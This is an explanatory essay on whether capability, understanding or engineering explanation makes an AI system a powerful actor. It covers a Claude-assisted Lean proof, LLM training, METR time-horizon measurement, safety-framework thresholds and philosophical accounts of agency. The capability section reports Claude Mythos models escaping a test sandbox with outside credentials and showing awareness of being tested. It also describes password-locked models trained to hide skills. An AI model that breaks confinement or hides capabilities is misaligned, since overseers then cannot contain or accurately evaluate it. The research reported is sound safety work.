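# Capability, understanding and engineering explanation as grounds for treating an AI system as a powerful actor

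## The systems in question and the two disputes about them

Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them first to predict the next piece of a text, and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. As these systems have taken on harder work, two disputes have arisen about them, and people often conflate them. The first is about whether we should treat an AI system as a powerful actor because of what it can do, or only if it also understands what it is doing. The second is about whether the competence of these systems exceeds what we can explain, or whether their training and design explain it fully, without appeal to a mind.

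### A proof found with an AI system

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's LLM. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns prime numbers, which look random individually but have a predictable average frequency. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that the primes' actual distribution never strays too far from the expected pattern.

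Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which software can check every step of a mathematical argument. A Lean check shows only that the code proves the statement at the head of the file, so someone must also confirm that the statement is the right one. Both checks were complete within a day. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, and separate programs then validated the proof.

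Alpöge chose the approach. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler setting but relies on a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge proposed replacing that technique with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude supplied the required length of the chain. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, in the newsletter thezvi, reprints a statement in which he wrote that from there "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he added in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own account of them "might make zero sense".

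The first question is whether Claude understood what it was doing, and whether that matters. The theorem holds either way, because Lean's checkers check every proof the same way, wherever it came from. But a person deciding what else to expect of such a system, or how much to entrust to it, might well want to know. The second question is whether we understand how Claude did it. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) expects most mathematicians to turn to that question next, and to ask whether the AI developed any new concepts on the way.

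### Two senses of "understanding"

The word "understanding" has a different subject in each of these questions. The first is about the system's understanding, such as whether Claude understands number theory, and the second is about our understanding of the system.

Public argument about AI easily shifts from one dispute to the other. In June 2025 the journalist Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that LLMs "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", a line that The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* quotes and attacks. In the same month Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Both could be right, since Harper was writing about what LLMs understand and Amodei about what their developers understand. The Axios column itself moves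 from developers who cannot explain particular outputs to the fear, some paragraphs later, that LLMs might one day think for themselves.

Whether people understand how a system works is a separate question from whether the system itself understands anything, as everyday cases show. Engineers understand a pocket calculator completely, but hardly anyone thinks the calculator understands arithmetic. A teacher can be sure that a pupil understands long division, although no neuroscientist could trace the division through the pupil's brain. So it takes a further premise to get from "we know how it was made" to "it understands nothing", or from "even its makers cannot explain it" to "there may be a mind in there", and people usually disagree about that premise. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, treat the two questions separately, first surveying what researchers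 have learned about the inner workings of LLMs and then taking up the debate over whether LLMs have any understanding.

The Riemann case is more complicated because there is also the question of whether people understand the proof. The Fields medallist James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understands it, according to IBTimes Australia. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof worthy of the name must give human beings insight. These comments concern the argument that Claude and Alpöge produced. Mathematicians may well master that argument in time, but they would still not know how the computation inside Claude arrived at it, just as a student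 can follow Stepanov's proof without knowing how Stepanov found it.

### How developers make an LLM

An LLM operates on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words, each with a number. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of values that one can think of as encoding the token's possible meanings. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where an operation called attention adjusts each token's vector based on the tokens before it. For example, the vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The final step gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming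 next. This design, the Transformer, dates from 2017 and underlies all modern LLMs.

What the network computes at each step depends on its weights (or parameters), billions of adjustable numbers. They start out essentially random. In the first stage of training, pretraining, software feeds the network a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and scores its predictions. For a text of N tokens, the score, called the loss, is

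L(w) = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1; w),

where w stands for all the weights together. If the network gave a probability of 0.01 to the token that in fact came next, that token adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the sum. Had the probability been 0.5, it would have added about 0.7. Lower is better. The software then works out, for every weight, how a slight increase would change the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces it:

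new w = old w − η × (slope of L with respect to w),

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. After a great many repetitions the network predicts text well, and nobody has told it any rule of grammar or fact of history along the way.

The result is a base model, which makes a poor assistant. For its article, The Argument asked the base version of GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model, who was president in 1880. The model continued the sentence instead of answering, because in ordinary text a phrase like that is usually followed by more of the same sentence. The continuation included invented details about a president who resigned under fire. When instructed to answer in iambic pentameter, the model likewise produced more suitable-looking text.

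Three further kinds of training close the gap. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's outputs, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of output more probable. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, often writing out a long chain of intermediate "reasoning" tokens before answering, and a program marks each attempt, for example by checking the final number, running tests on the software or verifying the proof in Lean. The training software then adjusts the weights to favour whatever the successful attempts had in common. Because no person has to supply a worked solution, this training can strengthen methods that nobody demonstrated.

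Critics and defenders of LLMs disagree about whether the finished product is still "just" a next-token predictor. The Argument denies that it is. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts that the description is accurate for the mechanism but not that it is a complete account of the system. Much of the disagreement arises because "next-token prediction" can refer to either a form of output or a goal of training. The first meaning fits every LLM at every stage, since the network always returns probabilities for the next token. The second fits only pretraining, because later stages reward outputs for being helpful or correct, whether or not they are likely in ordinary text.

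### What engineers wrote and what they did not

Engineers wrote the architecture (the arrangement of layers and the operations in them), the loss function, and the training code. People also selected the texts, wrote the instructions for raters, and chose the problems and the programs that grade the answers. The training process, rather than any person, set the values of the weights.

Axios contrasts LLMs with Microsoft Word, which follows instructions that people wrote. If Word breaks a page in an odd place, a programmer can in principle find the lines responsible. Claude suggested the square root of X as the length of the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof, where X is the length of the sum over prime numbers that the proof has to control. No programmer wrote a rule that yields that answer, which came from arithmetic on weights that nobody chose one by one.

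This is why people can say in good faith either "we know exactly how LLMs work" or "nobody knows how LLMs work." As Keller and Eisenmann point out, we understand the computer hardware very well, and the program that turns input into output is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications. But we don't know what individual weights are for, or what procedure billions of them carry out together.

The finished product also has both written and trained parts. Lin illustrates this with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the company's own app, filters on the server interrupt or overwrite answers about topics such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Engineers wrote those filters and could switch them off. But even without the filters, the model refuses such questions or gives the party line, because further training changed the same weights that hold its mathematical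 and programming skills. Outside groups have since reduced the refusals, but they had to retrain the model or edit its weights to do it.

### From model to agent

A trained model only turns text into probabilities for the next token. A surrounding program uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The weights stay fixed during use, so the model's only information about a conversation is the text it is given, including anything the surrounding program has stored elsewhere and pasted back in.

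The same program can treat some outputs as commands. When the model outputs a line in an agreed format, such as a request to list the files in a folder, the program executes it, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An LLM that uses tools in this way over many steps to work on a task is an AI agent. In one case The Argument describes, a user told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that a modified video game had crashed and that a screenshot of the error was on the desktop. The agent found the newest screenshot, read the error message, diagnosed the fault and changed the code, and the game then ran.

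An AI system's capabilities can depend as much on its tools as on its model's weights. Lin cites GeneGPT, in which researchers connected OpenAI's Codex model to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while LLMs without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A statement about what "the AI" can do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model, the tools and the surrounding program.

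### What the systems can do in December 2026

Progress has been fastest where software can check the answer. In 2025 LLMs reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, had failed to settle it but had found a different new result. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the result, and Claude and a staff member put it into Lean. The full proof followed three months later. By then, according to Hindustan Times, AI had helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September.

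Few people predicted this, even among those who knew well how LLMs are made. According to thezvi, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected in July that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still expected a proof around 2035. Claude's forecast for a 40-day window was 0.05%.

Outside mathematics, agents write and repair software, use a computer's files and programs, and work through long tasks with little supervision. It is less clear how far the mathematical ability extends. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it may signal something close to superintelligence, but the same models may equally keep struggling to plan a wedding.

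Reports of such work use many mental verbs. In Anthropic's account of the August result, Claude "volunteered" to draft a paper about the result and advised getting a human specialist to check it. The episode is hard to describe briefly without such verbs, and part of the disagreement is over whether to take them literally.

### The four claims

The first dispute is about when to treat a system as a powerful actor, meaning a system whose own choices of action can cause large effects, so that others must plan around what it will do. One side holds that capability is enough, so we should treat a system that can reliably do things with large effects as a powerful actor, whether or not it understands what it is doing. The other side holds that understanding is also needed, and that a system without it is a tool or a hazard, not an actor, however impressive its results.

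The second dispute is about what counts as an explanation. An engineering explanation accounts for a system's behaviour by its training, architecture or internal computation, without using mental terms. A mechanistic explanation is the most detailed kind, and identifies the internal parts and steps by which a trained model produces an output. One side claims that capabilities exceed mechanistic explanations, since LLMs can do many things for which nobody can yet identify the parts and steps. The other side claims that engineering explanations suffice, since training and architecture account for everything LLMs do and talk of understanding or mind adds nothing. The two claims are partly compatible, because a person can think that facts about training adequately explain a model's competence and also accept that nobody can trace the steps inside it.

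## What a capability is and how capability thresholds are set

Anyone who holds that capability is enough to make a system a powerful actor needs to say what a capability is. "Claude can prove theorems" might mean that Claude has done so once, that it does so whenever asked, or that it would do so if someone found the right way to ask. These differences matter in practice because companies and legislators have written safety rules that rely on the term.

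### Succeeding if it "tried"

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapt an older analysis of human abilities. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it to "try". A model can therefore have a capability that it is not using, just as a swimmer asleep on the beach can still swim.

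"Try" is in quotation marks because it is doubtful that a model tries in the sense that a swimmer does. If trying required an intention, nobody could establish what a model can do without first settling whether it has a mind. For an LLM, evaluators can replace intention with a weaker requirement, that the conditions direct the model's computation at the task. The simplest way to meet it is to give a clear instruction to a model trained to follow instructions. The base GPT-2's continuation of the question about the president in 1880 was not an attempt at an answer, so it is poor evidence of what the network had stored.

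A model that fails at a task when simply told to do it may succeed with a better prompt, worked examples, tools or a little further training. But if any amount of training counts, the analysis becomes trivial, because a large network can learn almost anything with enough training. The training has to bring out what the weights already support, though there is no sharp line between doing that and teaching a new skill. The amount of training required is a fair guide, since a skill that appears after a handful of examples was probably there before.

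"Reliably" also needs a number. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the probability P(q) that a model solves a problem q. The problem is effectively out of reach if P(q) is below some tiny bound ε, and the model has the capability if P(q) is at least δ, a chosen level of reliability. Between the two bounds, the model sometimes solves the problem by luck. The right δ depends on the use. A programmer whose colleagues review every change can work with a tool that succeeds half the time, but a power grid operator needs a more reliable one.

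### Successes, scores and tendencies

A single success is therefore weak evidence that a model has a capability, though one success can be all that anyone needs from a larger system. Suppose a model proves a certain kind of theorem in one attempt out of a hundred. If it is connected to Lean and makes 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and Lean can identify which proofs are valid. The combined system is reliable at proofs that the model alone usually gets wrong.

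In practice, however, repeated attempts at a task are often not independent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only on the tasks with mixed results.

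Benchmark scores average over many different items, and a model can miss an item because of ambiguous wording or because the grading software misread its answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar items. Models with equal scores can also differ in capability. When the best models all get nearly everything right on a benchmark, their scores no longer distinguish them, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that records of their work still could. The most successful method had a judge compare those records in pairs.

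A capability also differs from a propensity, which is what a system tends to do when nobody steers it towards or away from the behaviour. Anthropic tested several Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, on tasks that they could mostly solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and the later Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos 5 at finding security flaws, so the drop very likely reflects a change in propensity rather than a loss of skill. That change may be limited to tests, since the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models.

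### Elicitation

In AI evaluation, elicitation means searching for the conditions under which a model performs best. METR's staff first use a small set of practice tasks to choose the program surrounding the model and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, check that it had enough tokens to finish, and look for runs in which it got the score without doing the task as intended.

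Changing only the surrounding program can change a model's score. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used alternative. OpenAI's o3 scored significantly lower under Inspect on the same tasks, with the same weights.

Greenblatt and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), studied a harder case by training LLMs to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Further training on a few good demonstrations often fully restored the hidden skills, but training was less reliable without such demonstrations. This is a problem for testing dangerous capabilities, because evaluators may have no good demonstrations of the capability they are worried about.

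These results explain why failing a test is weaker evidence than passing it. A model that passes has done the task, barring cheating or a leaked answer key. A model that fails may lack the capability, or the evaluators may not have found the right conditions. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a capability or lack it, and that it passes our test 60% of the time if it has the capability and 2% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to 97%, but a failure lowers it only to 29%. If better elicitation raised the pass rate of capable models to 95%, a failure would lower the probability to about 5%. A failure is therefore stronger evidence the harder the evaluators tried to get a pass.

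### A worked measure: METR's time horizon

The most widely cited measure of what AI agents can do comes from Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mainly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it is predicted to complete half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

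The calculation fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. In the version that METR (2026) sets out, the probability of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the formula gives one half. Solving it for t gives the horizon at any other level of reliability:

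horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80%, the bracket is 1/4. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a β of about 0.81, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. GPT-5 should therefore succeed about 36% of the time on a task of 4 hours 34 minutes, twice its 50% horizon.

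By November 2026 the measured horizons were much longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If we assume GPT-5's slope, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to just under 5 hours at 80% and about 1 hour 50 minutes at 90%. At 99% it would be about six minutes, though METR doesn't report horizons at that level, because measuring them would require many more tasks and the results would depend heavily on small choices in the analysis.

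The slope of the curve matters a great deal here and is hard to estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. At that ratio, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of less than three. The gap is this wide partly because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the whole curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were strictly better.

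The long end of the scale is uncertain too. In METR's January 2026 suite, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other lengths were estimates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly all of the hardest tasks, too few failures remain to show where its limit lies. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November post uses harder tasks, but its title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

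The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

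It is still unclear how far these results extend beyond tasks that software can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

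Ordinary work also involves colleagues, unwritten knowledge and poorly specified goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the 23% in March. The rate varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research. The data do show that a 27-hour horizon doesn't predict performance inside a company. But they can't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because they describe a different kind of work and agents as OpenAI's staff use them.

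### Compute, capability, risk and outcome

Rules for powerful AI need a criterion for which models they cover, and the easiest to apply is the amount of computing used in training. The EU AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". That standard changes whenever the best models improve, so the Act presumes that a model meets it if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the developer can contest the presumption. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer knows these totals without testing the model, but they are only a proxy for capability, since better methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing.

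A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, usually by the help it could give a person. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, meaning help beyond what they would have had from other tools. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no countermeasures. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its account of Mythos 5.1 describes CB-1 as the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 as "functionally replacing rare expert talent". Anthropic regards the need for such talent as the main obstacle to developing a new weapon.

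Two models with the same capabilities can pose very different risks, depending on who has access, what safeguards are in place and what the models tend to do. A risk threshold takes these factors into account. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A risk threshold is closer to what people care about than a capability threshold, but nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

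Anthropic's threshold for AI research and development includes a test of real-world outcomes. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks, and its best guess was that progress in October was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

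A few days later, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 concluded that the model did not double the company's rate of progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi rejects that conclusion, citing an estimated speedup of 1.88 times (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28). The day after the release, Anthropic announced in an investor filing that it had met the threshold after all, because the rule covers acceleration that the company observes or expects, and it expected such acceleration from future models. A threshold that counted only observed outcomes would take effect only after the outcome had occurred. Adding "or expect" avoids that delay but makes the decision depend on a forecast.

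None of these definitions requires understanding, consciousness or any other mental state. Some use words that sound mental but define them functionally. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, for example, has a level for "situational awareness", which it explains as a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it runs in. SB 53 comes closest to requiring a mental state. Its list of catastrophic incidents includes unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Those crimes ordinarily require intent, but the comparison with a human lets the law classify the conduct without finding intent in the model.

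### Mythos 5.2 and biology

Anthropic's decision on whether Claude Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2 shows how a company applies a threshold stated in words. This judgement had been getting harder for some time. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 when it released the model, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision as an outside party and found that the case rested mostly on exercises in which the model failed to give the people working with it expert ideas, strategic judgement and well-calibrated technical advice. Anthropic also revised the threshold for novel weapons in August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

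For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again relied on people working with the model. Its report, which thezvi quotes, describes two scenarios with 16 participants each, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth elements. Graders scored the written results. Much of the evidence suggests a large effect. The estimated time to reproduce the work without the model was 15 working days, against 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. These are people's estimates, though, which can be well off.

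Other evidence suggested that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. No report to date had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant, overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work, and misjudged which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that it was highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis but had "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Because CB-2 concerns replacing rare experts, a model that does most of the work quickly but can't tell a good plan from a bad one doesn't meet it. Anthropic therefore decided that the model had not crossed the threshold.

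The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is a failure to perform, so it is only as strong as the elicitation. The teams also reported serious operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model. The same weights might have scored higher with better tools. thezvi agrees with the conclusion but complains that Anthropic never specified what result would have changed it, and doubts that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in capability before it happened.

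Despite the verdict, Anthropic released the model with restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards block most biology research tasks and pass them to an older model, Opus 5. Biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser restrictions. A member of the public and an approved laboratory may therefore use the same weights, with the same underlying capabilities, but get very different help.

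## What it means to treat a system as a powerful actor

Capability is only one part of a system's power, as the different restrictions on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 show. Power alone does not make something an actor, since earthquakes are powerful but are not actors.

### Power and actorhood

A powerful actor has both power and actorhood, two properties that often occur separately. Power is the size of the effects a system can bring about in the setting where it runs. It depends on capability, access, safeguards and the number of copies running. For example, a model that can write working attack code has little power on a computer with no network connection. A system is an actor to the extent that its effects depend on what it selects in pursuit of a goal.

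A hurricane is powerful but isn't an actor, because it doesn't select what it does in pursuit of a goal. A chess engine selects its moves in pursuit of checkmate, but it can't change anything beyond the board. Whether a threat is an actor matters when planning a defence, because an actor can search for weak points. A bank vault with one unlocked door protects very little, since a burglar will look for a way in, while a flood wall with one low section may still protect most of a town.

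The phrase "in pursuit of something" is the main difficulty, because it seems to imply a mind, which people who care only about capability hoped to avoid assuming. Several accounts of agency are meant to explain pursuit without first assuming a mind.

### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its present state. From the design stance, we assume it works as its maker intended, which is how we can know, without opening an alarm clock, that it will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. Then we predict it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

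For Dennett, having beliefs and goals is just being a system that this strategy predicts reliably and extensively. Someone playing against a strong chess engine can't calculate its next move from its code, but can be fairly sure that it will take an undefended queen. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses the same idea to rule out a pocket calculator. Saying that a calculator wants to get its sums right would predict nothing new, because the calculator doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state.

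Dung, like Dennett, holds that the stance picks out objective patterns in behaviour, in reply to the common complaint that it makes goals a matter of how we choose to look at things. Two observers may use different words for the engine's aim, but they can't both be right if one expects it to take the queen and the other expects it not to.

### Changing what the actions do

A system can also look purposeful by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Someone who only watched the rock could easily summarise its behaviour as "minimise the flow", but the rock would not adjust if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would adjust if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper therefore defines an agent as a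 system that would change its policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, if those actions had different effects.

Their main illustration is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can step left or right, but there is ice. It moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse steps right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

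pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it steps left the chance is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese steps right. Now suppose someone changes the ice so that p is 0.25. Stepping right gives 0.30 and stepping left gives 0.70, so a mouse that has learned about the new ice will step left in order to slide right. A clockwork mouse built to step right would have looked just as clever before the change, and would now usually miss the cheese.

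Whether a system passes the test can depend on where we draw its boundary. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone fails. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to changes in what actions do, but the trained policy generally does not, because it is frozen after training.

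An agent built on an LLM can adapt to new information even though the LLM's weights are also frozen during use, because it receives new text at every step. If we tell it that the "delete" command now makes a copy, or if it discovers this from an error message, it can change its plan with the same weights. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because we can easily tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed. By that standard, an AI agent also passes the test in the cases where it does adapt.

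Other accounts leave out the creation process. The only test in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) is whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a hidden situation, and its behaviour as a solution to a decision problem. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem of acting well on incomplete information.) An advantage of this approach is that we don't need to know the machine's history. But it allows even a machine with no outputs to be interpreted as "acting". Such a machine may interest theorists of agency, but nobody has to plan around it, because it can't affect anything outside itself.

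### Agency by degrees

Dung doubts that any single test can do all the work we want from the notion of an agent. He proposes five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness, in its minimal form, is the pattern that the intentional stance picks out. In its stronger form, the system represents possible outcomes and their value, and chooses actions accordingly.
- Autonomy is the ability to start and continue acting without someone's deliberate intervention, and to learn instead of relying on built-in knowledge.
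- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else carrying out the action.
- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time, including steps that are useful only for what comes later.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons, which on Dung's proposal means having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and to endorse or revise them.

Researchers can study each of these. For example, they use outcome devaluation to test whether an animal has the stronger kind of goal-directedness. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make that food unpleasant to the rat, and then see whether it presses less or keeps pressing out of habit.

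On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another without qualification only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. A bacterium has more efficacy than a chess program trained by reinforcement learning, but the program is better at planning, so neither has more agency overall. The one fixed requirement for agency is minimal goal-directedness. A system without it is not an agent, even if it moves around by itself and knocks things over.

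None of the five requires consciousness by definition, though Dung leaves open whether some forms of agency in fact depend on it. He discusses LLMs as chatbots, which he scores at zero for autonomy and efficacy because ChatGPT waited for a prompt and produced only text. Connecting the same kind of model to tools changes both scores without changing the weights.

### Six cases

The accounts agree about hurricanes and mostly agree about corporations. They come apart in between.

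| System | Power | Intentional stance | Causal test | Dung's dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | Very large | Goals add nothing to the weather model | Fails | No goals, so not an agent |
| Virus | Tiny for one particle, very large in a pandemic | Useful for the evolving lineage, not for the particle | Fails alone, passes together with natural selection | Borderline, since it is inert outside a cell |
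| Thermostat | Small | Works, but a wiring diagram is almost as simple | Fails alone, passes together with its designers | A trace of goal-directedness |
| Chess engine | None outside the game | Very useful | Fails alone, passes together with its programmers or training | Clear goals, planning if it learned to play, little efficacy |
| Corporation | Often large | Very useful | Passes | Some of all five, acting through its members |
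| AI agent | Depends on access and number of copies | Very useful | Passes if it learns of the change and adapts | Clear goals and planning, efficacy through tools, intentionality disputed |

The virus is the most instructive of the cases without a mind. A viral lineage responds to a vaccine because variants that avoid immunity leave more descendants, even though no single particle responds. Public health officials have to plan around that response, much as they would around an opponent's. Unlike an opponent, however, selection has no foresight and can't prepare for next year's vaccine.

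Corporations show that an actor can lack a single mind. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organised groups are agents in their own right, and one of their reasons is a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors will close a factory only if it is unsafe and the company can afford to close it. Ann thinks both are true, so she would close it. Ben thinks the factory is unsafe but the company can't afford to close it. Cal thinks the company can afford to close it but the factory is safe. Ben and Cal would therefore keep it open. If the board votes on all three questions, it contradicts itself, because majorities agree that the factory is unsafe and that closing it is affordable, but a majority also opposes closing it. To be consistent, the board may have to let the first two votes decide the third, and close a factory that most of its directors would keep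 open.

We therefore can't always predict a company's decision by counting its members' opinions on the question. We need to know its procedures, past commitments and goals. Hardly anyone infers from this that companies have experiences.

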